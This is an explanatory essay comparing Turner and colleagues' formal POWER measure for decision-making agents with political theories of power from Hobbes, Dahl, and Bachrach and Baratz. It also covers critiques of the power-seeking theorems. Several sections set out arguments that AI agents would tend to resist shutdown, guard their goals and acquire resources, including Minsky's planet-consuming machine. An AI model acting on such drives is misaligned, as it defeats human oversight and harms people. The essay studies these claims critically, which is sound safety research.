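# Formal POWER and power over others: average optimal value compared with political, economic and social power

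## Two meanings of power

The word "power" has two main meanings in political theory, and people often shift between them in everyday speech. A woman who learns to swim gains power in the sense of ability. She can now cross a river, or get home if her boat tips over, without anyone else having to act differently. A bricklayer whose firm makes him foreman gains power in the sense of command. Six other people now go where he sends them, though he is no better at laying bricks.

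Someone who learns to swim gains *power-to*, an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes. Someone who becomes a foreman gains *power-over*, one agent's capacity to determine or change what another agent does, wants or can choose. A castaway alone on an island can gain power-to by learning to swim, but cannot have power-over because it requires at least one other agent.

Power as ability and power as command over others are the "two great, rival conceptions of power" in modern thought, according to the political theorist Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023). Those who favor the first can cite the word's origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin traced it to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Since Robert Dahl's work of 1957, much of political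 science has instead used "power" to mean command, where one person gets another to do what he otherwise would not. Theorists still disagree about whether command is itself a kind of ability, since a foreman who commands workers can get a wall built that he could not build alone.

Researchers in artificial intelligence began using the word later, for a different problem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines POWER mathematically as, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. This measures the agent's ability, but much of the worry behind the definition is about machines gaining control over people.

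### Hobbes's two definitions

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes managed to define power both ways, eleven years apart.

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes first defines a man's power as his faculties of body and mind, together with what they win for him, such as riches, a place of authority or the favour of friends. But because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, and equal powers destroy each other when opposed, Hobbes concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another".

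An example with invented numbers shows how odd this is. Two men pull on a rope, one with a force of 10 and the other with a force of 7, so the stronger man's power is 3. Both train for a year and now pull with 20 and 17. The stronger man's power is still 3, so neither man has gained any power, although both are much stronger. This result depends on the word "because", since one man's strength cancels another's only where the two oppose each other. A woman swimming across an empty river has no opponent, so nobody's strength cancels hers.

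Having more power than someone is also not quite the same as commanding him, since one man can be stronger than another without ever telling him what to do. Abizadeh still treats the passage as an early expression of the power-over tradition, which defines power as an unequal relation between agents, while the rival tradition defines it as a relation between an agent and a result.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes no longer includes the subtraction in his definition. A man's power is now "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", with no reference to a second man. The word "apparent" leaves the good to the judgement of whoever pursues it, so the definition fits both a miser and a monk. Hobbes separates natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which are means of acquiring still more. He thinks power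 is like fame in that it grows as it proceeds.

Hobbes defines power as means to an end, with no mention of anyone else, but the examples he gives a few lines later involve other people. Having servants is power, and so is having friends, "for they are strengths united". He says the greatest human power is the one that most men make by uniting their powers, by consent, in a single person or a state. Servants fit his definition because they are useful for nearly anything. *Leviathan* also keeps traces of the older comparison, since it describes natural power as the "eminence" of a man's faculties, and a faculty can only be eminent if other people have less of it.

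Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early works of 1640 and 1642 and his later ones because the early view had internal difficulties. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two passages as parts of a single doctrine.

### A robot and five rooms

The AI definition needs a handful of terms from the mathematics of decisions, and one small example can carry all of them.

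A robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a closet, and the right door leads to a corridor, which leads to a library and a kitchen. These five places make up the robot's whole world. The doors open one way only, so once the robot enters the closet, the library or the kitchen, it stays there for good.

The robot is the *agent*, the thing that chooses; the term does not imply that it has a mind. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, which here is just the room the robot is in, one of five. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent in a state, such as left or right in the hall. The *transition function* is the rule that determines which state follows each action. It can involve chance (a sticky door might open nine times in ten), but it can depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Mathematicians call a world of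 this form a Markov decision process.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The robot has four policies, because it has two choices in the hall and two in the corridor. A policy specifies actions even for rooms the robot will never enter. "Go left, and if ever in the corridor take the kitchen" and "go left, and if ever in the corridor take the library" are therefore different policies, even though the robot goes to the closet and stays there under both.

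A *reward function* represents the robot's goal by giving each state a number. Suppose the owners of the house want the dishes washed and otherwise want the robot out of the way. They might assign 10 to the kitchen, 6 to the closet, 2 to the library, and 0 to the hall and the corridor. The robot receives a room's number on every turn it spends there.

The *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5 a reward one turn away counts for half, a reward two turns away for a quarter, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. The closet pays less than the kitchen, but it starts paying one turn sooner, so the better choice depends on γ. These are the total discounted rewards for a robot that starts in the hall:

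| Room where the robot ends up | Total at γ = 0.5 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Closet | 6 | 54 |
| Library | 1 | 16.2 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 81 |

At γ = 0.5 the robot should go left, and at γ = 0.9 it should go right and on to the kitchen. The best choice changes at γ = 0.6. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest total that any policy can obtain from that state, for a given reward function and discount rate. A policy that obtains the optimal value in every state is an optimal policy. The hall's optimal value is therefore 6 at γ = 0.5 and 81 at γ = 0.9.

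Optimal value depends on where the agent stands. At γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 90, the hall 81 and the closet only 60, because a robot in the closet can no longer reach the kitchen. Optimal value also depends on the goal. If the owners assign a reward of 1 to the library and 0 everywhere else, the corridor is worth 9, the hall 8.1 and the closet 0. POWER averages optimal value over a range of reward functions, with some rescaling, so that the score describes the room without being tied to a single goal.

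There is only one agent in this house. If a caretaker also walked the corridors and locked doors at night, this kind of model would include the caretaker's habits in the transition function, along with the doors. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, treats noughts and crosses the same way. It fixes the opponent's replies in advance and makes them part of the rule for what follows each move.

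### Why AI researchers wanted a definition

Interest in power came out of Omohundro's (2007) argument, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

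*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named this idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis holds that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five kinds: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. An agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi does not value survival or electricity for their own sake, but it will calculate more digits if it has both. Even an agent with a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips can use extra resources to count them again.

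Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that filing a tax return is useful for most goals a person might have, but nobody has a drive to do it.

Power is not among his five, but Turner saw it as underlying them. In his companion post, he takes three unrelated goals (making paperclips, keeping a webcam's pixels blue, making people look happy) and observes that each one favours resisting shutdown, gaining computing resources and preventing changes to the goal. He suggests that these strategies all maintain or gain power over the future "in some sense". Later writers often state the thesis directly in terms of power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes it as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and will pursue it for that reason. It examines how much the theorems developed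 around that claim bear on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The claim that intelligent machines would seek power "in some sense" was too vague. Its critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, suspected that people were projecting a human appetite for power onto machines that need not have one. Answering them required defining power without mentioning appetites, then showing that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek it.

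If γ is close to 1 in the robot's house, almost all the reward comes from the room where the robot finally stays. If the closet, the library and the kitchen are also equally likely to be the best of the three, going right is optimal for two goals out of three. Turner gets the same fraction in a toy world with the same structure, where the agent can eat candy now or wait and choose between chocolate and a hug. None of the robot's goals puts any special value on the corridor, which is worth entering because of the rooms beyond it. If the closet instead represents being switched off, two goals out of three are better served by the robot staying on.

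### Power over the environment and power over humans

Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments where something can shut the agent down or destroy it, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. In their summary, they call this a tendency to "seek power over the environment". A few lines into the introduction, they write that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans".

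The word "over" means different things in "power over the environment" and "power over humans". The environment of a Markov decision process is a set of states and a rule for moving between them, and power over it is an ability to do things, like a swimmer's. Power over humans sounds more like a foreman's authority over workers. Turner and colleagues make clear that they mean the first kind when they define the term. They follow what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their examples are money, which helps with most goals, and physical restraint, which hinders most.

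Turner and colleagues repeat an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. The people lose everything without taking an order from anyone.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" the pursuit of POWER tends to disempower others. Bostrom's earlier argument for unlimited acquisition leaves a similar gap. It is strongest for an agent without serious rivals, and he grants that competition among agents of similar strength complicates the picture in ways nobody fully understands.

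A separate doubt is how far any of this applies to the AI systems that people actually train. In 2023 Turner added a note to his own post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Even if the theorems described real machines perfectly, they would cover only what one agent can do in a world where everyone else is treated as part of the environment. They would leave open the conditions under which an agent's gain in ability gives it control over other people or reduces what those people can do.

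## POWER as average optimal value

At a discount rate of 0.9, the hall was worth 81 when the robot's owners wanted clean dishes and 8.1 when they cared only about the library. To get a single number for the hall, Turner and colleagues averaged optimal value over many goals and then corrected the average in two ways.

### Averaging over goals

If nobody yet knows what the owners will want, we can draw a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the five rooms, with every number equally likely and no draw affecting another. Each set of five rewards is a complete goal. We calculate a room's optimal value for many such goals, until the average settles. That average is the room's *average optimal value*. The rule that determines how likely each goal is (here, independent uniform draws) is the *distribution* of goals. The definition allows any distribution whose rewards stay within fixed bounds.

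The closet is the easiest case, because the robot has no choices there. If the closet's reward is r, the robot collects r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). The average r is 1/2, so the closet's average optimal value is 1 at γ = 0.5, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

These figures are a poor guide to power, for two reasons. Part of each total is the reward for being in the closet on the present turn, and nothing the robot does can change where it already is. If the owners probably liked having it in the closet, the closet would score well for that alone. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the reward for the present state. The totals also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, although a robot stuck in a closet can do no more at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.5. From the next turn onwards the rewards carry weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse of that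 sum turns the total into a weighted average of reward per turn. With both corrections, the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, V*(s, γ) is its optimal value for a given goal, and R(s) is that goal's reward at s. For the closet, subtracting r from r/(1 − γ) gives γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, whose average is 1/2. The closet's POWER is therefore 1/2 at every discount rate.

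POWER is the reward per turn an agent can expect, starting next turn, if it plays perfectly for whichever goal it turns out to have. With independent uniform rewards, an agent with no choices has a POWER of 1/2, and no state has a lower POWER. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER can't exceed the highest reward in any state, averaged over the possible goals. An agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in one step and stay there.

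### Counting permanent outcomes

A robot in the corridor can step into the library or the kitchen and stay for good. It will pick whichever has the higher reward, so the corridor's POWER is the average of the larger of two uniform draws.

The same reasoning works for any number of rooms. The largest of n draws falls below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under the graph of its probability of exceeding x, from x = 0 to x = 1. The average of the largest draw is therefore 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

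If the only reachable states are n permanent outcomes, each one step away, and rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], POWER is n/(n + 1) and does not depend on the discount rate. The corridor with two rooms has a POWER of 2/3, and one with three would have 3/4.

The rule has sharply diminishing returns. A second outcome adds 1/6 to POWER, while a tenth adds 1/110. A mansion with a thousand rooms scores barely higher than one with a hundred, because the best of a hundred uniform draws is already close to 1. This result comes mostly from the uniform distribution. If each room instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, POWER is about 0.10 with a hundred rooms and about 0.63 with a thousand.

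The closet is one step from the hall, and the library and kitchen are two, so the hall's POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12. This is 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next turn, because it has two next rooms to choose from, and close to 3/4 for a very patient agent, because it has three permanent rooms to choose from. At γ = 0.9, it is about 0.73.

The robot's POWER therefore falls whichever way it leaves the hall, to 2/3 if it goes right and to 1/2 if it goes left. Turner and colleagues call an action POWER-seeking only in comparison with another action. Going right seeks more POWER than going left because it leads to a state with more POWER, even though the robot ends up with less than it started with.

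Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent's POWER therefore changes noticeably only when it takes a step it cannot quickly undo.

### The three states in the paper's example

The paper's running example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a region on the left, enter a region on the right, or go straight to a terminal state. The agent can never leave the terminal state, which can represent shutdown. Like the closet, the terminal state has POWER 1/2.

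From one state in the right-hand region, the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. These are two permanent outcomes, so the state's POWER is 2/3.

The left-hand region has a state that looks almost the same. The agent can stay put or step to a neighbour, but from the neighbour it must come straight back. The present state has reward a and the neighbour has reward b. If a is larger, the agent stays and gets a every turn. If b is larger, it moves back and forth, collecting b, a, b, a, and the weighted average is (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit the expression (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). On average, max(a, b) is 2/3 and a is 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

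When γ is close to 0 this is nearly 2/3, the same as on the right, because an agent that looks only one turn ahead has the same two choices in both places. It falls to about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1, because a more patient agent gives more weight to later turns and can collect the better neighbour's reward only every other turn.

An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, works poorly for cases like this. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after a fixed number of steps, which someone has to choose. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which the score keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

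### What the theorems prove

All these values assume uniformly distributed rewards, and other distributions can reverse the ranking. If the agent's goal is certain to be "1 for the terminal state, 0 for everything else", the terminal state has the highest POWER. The theorems therefore concern "most" goals, in an unusual sense of "most" that the robot's house can illustrate.

The owners' goal gave 10 to the kitchen, 6 to the closet, 2 to the library and 0 to the hall and corridor. Assigning those five numbers to the five rooms in every possible way produces sixty different goals. A very patient robot should go left for twenty of them and right for the other forty, the same two thirds as before.

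Turner and colleagues call the sixty goals the *orbit* of the original one, and they liken the comparison across an orbit to a vote. A distribution of goals also has an orbit, which they build by shuffling the states in the same way. A claim such as "right is better than left" holds for most goals if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the reverse claim.

Right is best for at least as many goals as left, because every goal for which left is best has a partner for which right is best. Swapping the closet's number with the kitchen's turns a goal for which the closet is best into one for which the kitchen is best. Different goals have different partners, so no partner is counted twice. Right is also best for the goals for which the library is best, which are not used in this pairing.

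In the general theorem, a state's options are records, one for each policy, of how much discounted time an agent starting there would spend in each state. One state has more options than another if its list of records contains a copy of the other's list after some pairs of states swap labels. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate.

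A companion result covers actions. An action that keeps options open tends to be optimal when it offers a copy of everything the other action offers, and when the agent can reach the options each action leads to only by choosing that action now. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who needs groceries and can telephone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". After the insult, the caller still has every option except those that involve being driven.

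Turner called the matching condition "pretty delicate", and the robot's house does not meet it. The closet is one step from the hall and the library is two steps away, so no relabelling makes the records of time match exactly. The theorem therefore does not apply to the hall at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, although under uniform rewards going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which is more than half.

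A third theorem avoids the problem by considering only agents that maximise long-run average reward. Travel time doesn't matter to such an agent, so we only need to compare the places, or repeating cycles of places, where it can end up. This theorem does apply to the house. It also gives the result about shutdown, since a single shutdown state is one ending and staying on usually leads to several. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends on one particular "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other endings. Most ways of scoring the endings therefore favour survival, including ones that are nothing like the game's own points.

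Daniel Filan, the interviewer, noticed that this depends on the screens being different. If every game ended on the same blank "game over" screen, there would be only one ending to count. Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then have no general tendency to stay alive. Whoever defines the states decides whether two endings count as one, and that decision can change the theorem's conclusion.

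Seeking POWER is not always optimal, because a state can have a high average value over goals even when going there wastes time for most of them. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet under uniform rewards the first move is optimal for a third of goals and the second for two thirds. In the interview, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend an extra turn upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases POWER, but most people want to be somewhere else and would do better to go straight there.

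### The man facing a dozen soldiers

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each goal, however obscure. In a 2020 talk, Turner, who goes by TurnTrout online, described a man about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. Some bizarre series of twitches would probably incapacitate soldiers who were looking at him, since brains are not secure systems. The best policy for nearly any goal would begin with those twitches, so the man still has a great deal of POWER by this definition.

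The objection does not depend on whether such twitches exist. As Turner and colleagues remark in an appendix, there is a policy under which the reader of their paper buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

Turner fixes this by measuring what a particular algorithm would achieve instead of what the best policy would achieve. Here the algorithm is the man's way of thinking, treated as a procedure that takes a goal and his experience so far and returns a plan. His score is the average result over many different goals. It is low because, for almost every goal, he would plead, run or freeze, and the soldiers would shoot him.

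The formal version in the appendix replaces the optimal policy with whatever policy the agent would come up with. In its example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions at every step. Going left leads to a place where half the actions produce one permanent outcome and half produce another. Going right leads to a place where one action produces one outcome, a second action produces another, and all the rest produce a third. A perfect agent has more POWER on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). An agent that searches by trial and error will in practice never find the two actions that lead to the first two outcomes, so the right offers it only the third, worth 1/2, and it does better on the left.

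The same agent gains power by learning. Its score from the starting point is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows the easy routes to three outcomes, and 5/6 if it ever finds all five. This seems closer to what people mean by "knowledge is power".

The repaired measure is harder to apply. Ben Pace, an audience member, asked how anyone could tell which plans a given person or machine is able to find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's experience or search time, but admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer. Filan pointed out that many trained systems have no separate goal that could be replaced with another. For example, a program that has learned to play one Atari game only plays that game. Turner replied that the division into a goal and a procedure may not be literally true of a person either, but is still useful for understanding what people mean by power. That is a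 reasonable defence of the measure as an idea, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the power of an actual machine.

There is a similar gap between the theorems and the systems that people train. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of its environment. Turner told Filan that the paper alone should not much change anyone's estimate of the real risk from AI. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the results to many suboptimal decision rules, but he later conceded to a critic that reasoning from optimal policies at all had been misguided.

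### Who chooses the goals?

After the same talk, an audience member named Habryka objected that averaging "is not a free operation", because someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets. If the average covered only strange goals that favour being unable to act, an agent would score highest by switching itself off.

Turner replied that in a world with finitely many states, spreading the weight evenly, or at least treating every state alike, recovers the normal notion of power. The later theorems assume less, since they start from any distribution and count the members of its orbit for which the result holds. They still count every member equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to occur in practice, and they add elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

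Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this concession removes most of the theorems' apparent significance. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of swaps that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one. An agent acts on the goal it has, so counting the goals produced by swapping values is informative only if the process that produced the agent could easily have given it those goals instead.

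His other example is about which states go on the list. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so by the theorem most goals favour going in. If each of its states is something harmless, like counting sheep, the designers have an easy way to get rid of a dangerous machine. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably answer that a clever agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but he notes that it abandons the method of counting states that produced the shutdown result.

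Thorstad seems right that the theorems cannot settle what real agents will want. A defender can still argue that most things people might ask of a machine concern the outside world, where there are many different outcomes to care about, and that hardly any concern the details of its sleep. This claim about goals is plausible, but supporting it requires knowledge of how designers choose goals and how training instils them. Turner's thesis includes results for cases where only some reward functions are plausible, which is a step in this direction.

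### Is it trivial that power is useful?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises a different worry. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course power is useful, whatever the ends. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful in this sense if they require no sacrifice, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will carry candles or dance.

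If "power" instead means having more options, the claim is no longer trivial, but Gallow doubts it is always true. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more choices than other people can cause resentment. He also distinguishes whether something is worth having from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his projects, but he has no plans to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and he would probably fail.

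The objection that POWER is trivial fails in one respect, because POWER does not depend on the agent's actual goals, and the teleporter example shows that seeking it can be a mistake for most goals. A fair objection is that the definition treats deliberation as effortless, although understanding a menu of options can take effort.

Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow directly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He grants that his own simplest theorems are elementary, but gives two reasons to find them interesting. First, an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it, so the theorems bear on what agents would risk for power. Second, they explain several of the more particular goals on Bostrom's list. Survival is one example, because a dead agent's only prospect is whatever happens without it, which a living agent could usually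 bring about by doing nothing, and the living agent has other choices as well. Information is another, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway.

The point about what agents would give up for power is a good reply to the birthday candles example, since most agents would accept free candles but give up nothing to get them. Tarsney does not say how much an agent would give up for power, though, and the amount could be tiny. In Gallow's example, becoming a billionaire would be worth some sacrifice, but not the one it actually requires.

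### Three ways to rank positions by power

Tarsney does without a number. In his setting an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and a position in the tree is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries. He assumes an agent that maximises the expected value of a randomly generated goal. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, rule no goal out, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then defines "wider range" in several ways, of which these are the main three:

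| Ordering | Position X ranks above position Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to spare in every direction | Almost surely chooses X |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers every lottery in a relabelled copy of Y, and more | Chooses X at least as often as Y |

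A wheel that stops on red, green or blue illustrates the difference between inclusion and interiority. In position Y, the agent must accept equal chances of the three colours. In position X, it can keep those chances or move some probability from green to red. X includes Y, but an agent that prefers green to red gains nothing from the extra options and may as well toss a coin to choose between X and Y. If no agent likes two colours equally, half of all agents strictly prefer X and the other half toss the coin, so agents choose X three times in four. If X instead allows small shifts of probability from any colour to any other, every agent with a preference can improve its prospects, and Tarsney proves that it will then choose X with probability 1.

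He suggests that money, energy and computing power, which help with almost any goal, can confer power in the sense of interiority. He admits that this idealises a good deal. Both inclusion and interiority require X to give up nothing, and most real choices rule something out.

Permuted inclusion is more flexible because it ignores which outcomes are on offer. It is the closest of the three to Turner and colleagues' comparison of options, but it supports the weakest conclusion. In Tarsney's counterexample, put in terms of the wheel, going up gives red a chance of 1/2, green 1/3 and blue 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with red at 1/3 and green at 1/2, the other with red at 1/6 and green at 2/3, and both with blue at 1/6. Swapping red and green turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down ranks as more powerful. Yet agents are no more likely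 to go down than up, because every agent that prefers red to green goes up, every agent that prefers green goes down, and the two groups are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it. Under a fourth ordering, which combines relabelling with room to spare, agents are strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position.

All four orderings leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no ordering could rank every pair and still guarantee even the weaker kind of prediction. The proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with chances of 1/3 each. The second lets it triple the odds of any one outcome, which then has a chance of 1/2, while the rest have 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should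 choose the first position, because eliminating the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the second position would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second position, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

Tarsney thinks such gaps matter less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, but they are common elsewhere. POWER has no gaps because it takes a distribution of goals as input and assigns every state a single number. In this example, the power to eliminate and the power to boost both score 0.6 if rewards are independent and uniform. Eliminating scores higher if agents usually like three of the four outcomes, and boosting scores higher if they usually like only one.

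## Power over others: from Dahl to Lukes

POWER measures what one agent can achieve in its environment. Political scientists more often ask who can get whom to do what, and Robert Dahl proposed a formula for this in *The Concept of Power* (1957).

### With and without A

Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mad if he took the credit. If a policeman stands at a junction where traffic normally goes straight on and signals drivers to turn, they turn. The drivers do as they are told in both cases, but only the policeman changes what they do. Dahl's "intuitive idea" is therefore that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise have done. A and B may be individuals, groups, offices or governments, but both must be human.

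It is not very informative to say that the President has power over Congress, so Dahl asks for four further details. The *base* of A's power is whatever A can draw on, such as a President's patronage, veto or charm. The base does nothing by itself, and the *means* are the ways A puts it to use, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of responses A can affect, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The *amount* is how far A's action changes the chance of a response. If w is something A might do and x is something B might do, the amount is:

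M = (probability that B does x if A does w) − (probability that B does x if A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so M, the change in probability, is 0 and Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of Dahl's power is his right to fail students, and the means is the threat.

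In a less extreme example, the chance that the Senate votes for higher taxes rises from 0.1 to 0.4 if the President makes a televised appeal, so M is 0.3. The Senate will probably still vote no, but the President has some power over it.

M can also be negative. Dahl supposes that whenever he asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would have stayed at home if nobody had asked. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that A can exploit such spite by ordering the opposite of what A wants. In Dahl's example, the father could keep his son at home by telling him to go swimming.

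Dahl adds that there must be some connection between A and B, and that A must act before B responds. We can use the second condition to identify a figurehead. If a company's officials obey every new policy its president announces, he seems to run the company, but he may be a figurehead if the head of sales suggested each policy to him first.

### Thirty-four senators

Comparing two people's power is harder than detecting it. Dahl can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks we can't say who has more power unless we decide to treat the two cases as comparable, because we have no rule for combining the number of people affected, the range of things they do and the change in probability into one scale.

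Dahl therefore kept to a narrow comparison. With his colleagues March and Nasatir, he ranked the 34 US senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Ideally, they would have measured how often the Senate passed a bill when a given senator worked for it, worked against it or did nothing. Nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, so they used the senators' votes instead.

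They then compared senators in pairs. In the ordinary case, Senator George counts as more powerful than Senator Knowland if the Senate is more likely to pass a bill that George supports and Knowland opposes than one that Knowland supports and George opposes. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes.

George, Hoey and Maybank ranked high on both the tax and foreign policy lists. Millikin and Byrd, who had each spent at least five years on the Finance Committee, ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy. Wiley and Green, who had each spent at least five years on the Foreign Relations Committee, ranked high on foreign policy and low on taxes. Dahl found the results roughly consistent with what people already knew about the Senate.

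Dahl's rankings of senators have a serious flaw, which he calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no views of his own, who always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it, would get the highest rank, even though the Senate would have power over him. Dahl has no evidence that Hoey simply followed George, but if Hoey did, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anybody. Dahl's definition of power depends on what B would have done if A had done nothing, and a list of votes doesn't record that.

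### Issues that never come up

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, counting who got proposals adopted and who blocked them. Different people succeeded in different issue areas, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

Bachrach and Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), objected that Dahl's method captures only one of power's two faces. Their evidence included a citizens' commission that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power, although he noticed that the mayor was good at guessing what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose.

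A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described *nondecision-making*, the practice of keeping decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Their example is Springdale, a small American town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet, because rural values prevailed, few of the town's leaders were professionals, and the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. Dahl's New Haven method would have found no exercise of power in Springdale, because nobody made a proposal that could be voted down.

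Critics asked how anyone could study things that do not happen, since there are infinitely many of them. Bachrach and Baratz answered that although a nondecision is invisible, a researcher can observe the grievance and the customs that keep people from voicing it. This reply is sensible, but it limits their method to cases where a grievance exists.

They also use the word "power" more narrowly than Dahl. For them, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B gives way for fear of what A will do. They imagine three men approaching an armed sentry, who orders each of them to halt or be shot:

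- The first is a trained soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries. The sentry has authority over him, but not power.
- The second is a saboteur who rushes the gate and dies. The sentry has used force, having failed to get the man to comply.
- The third wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. He has power over the sentry, who faces disgrace or prison if he does not fire.

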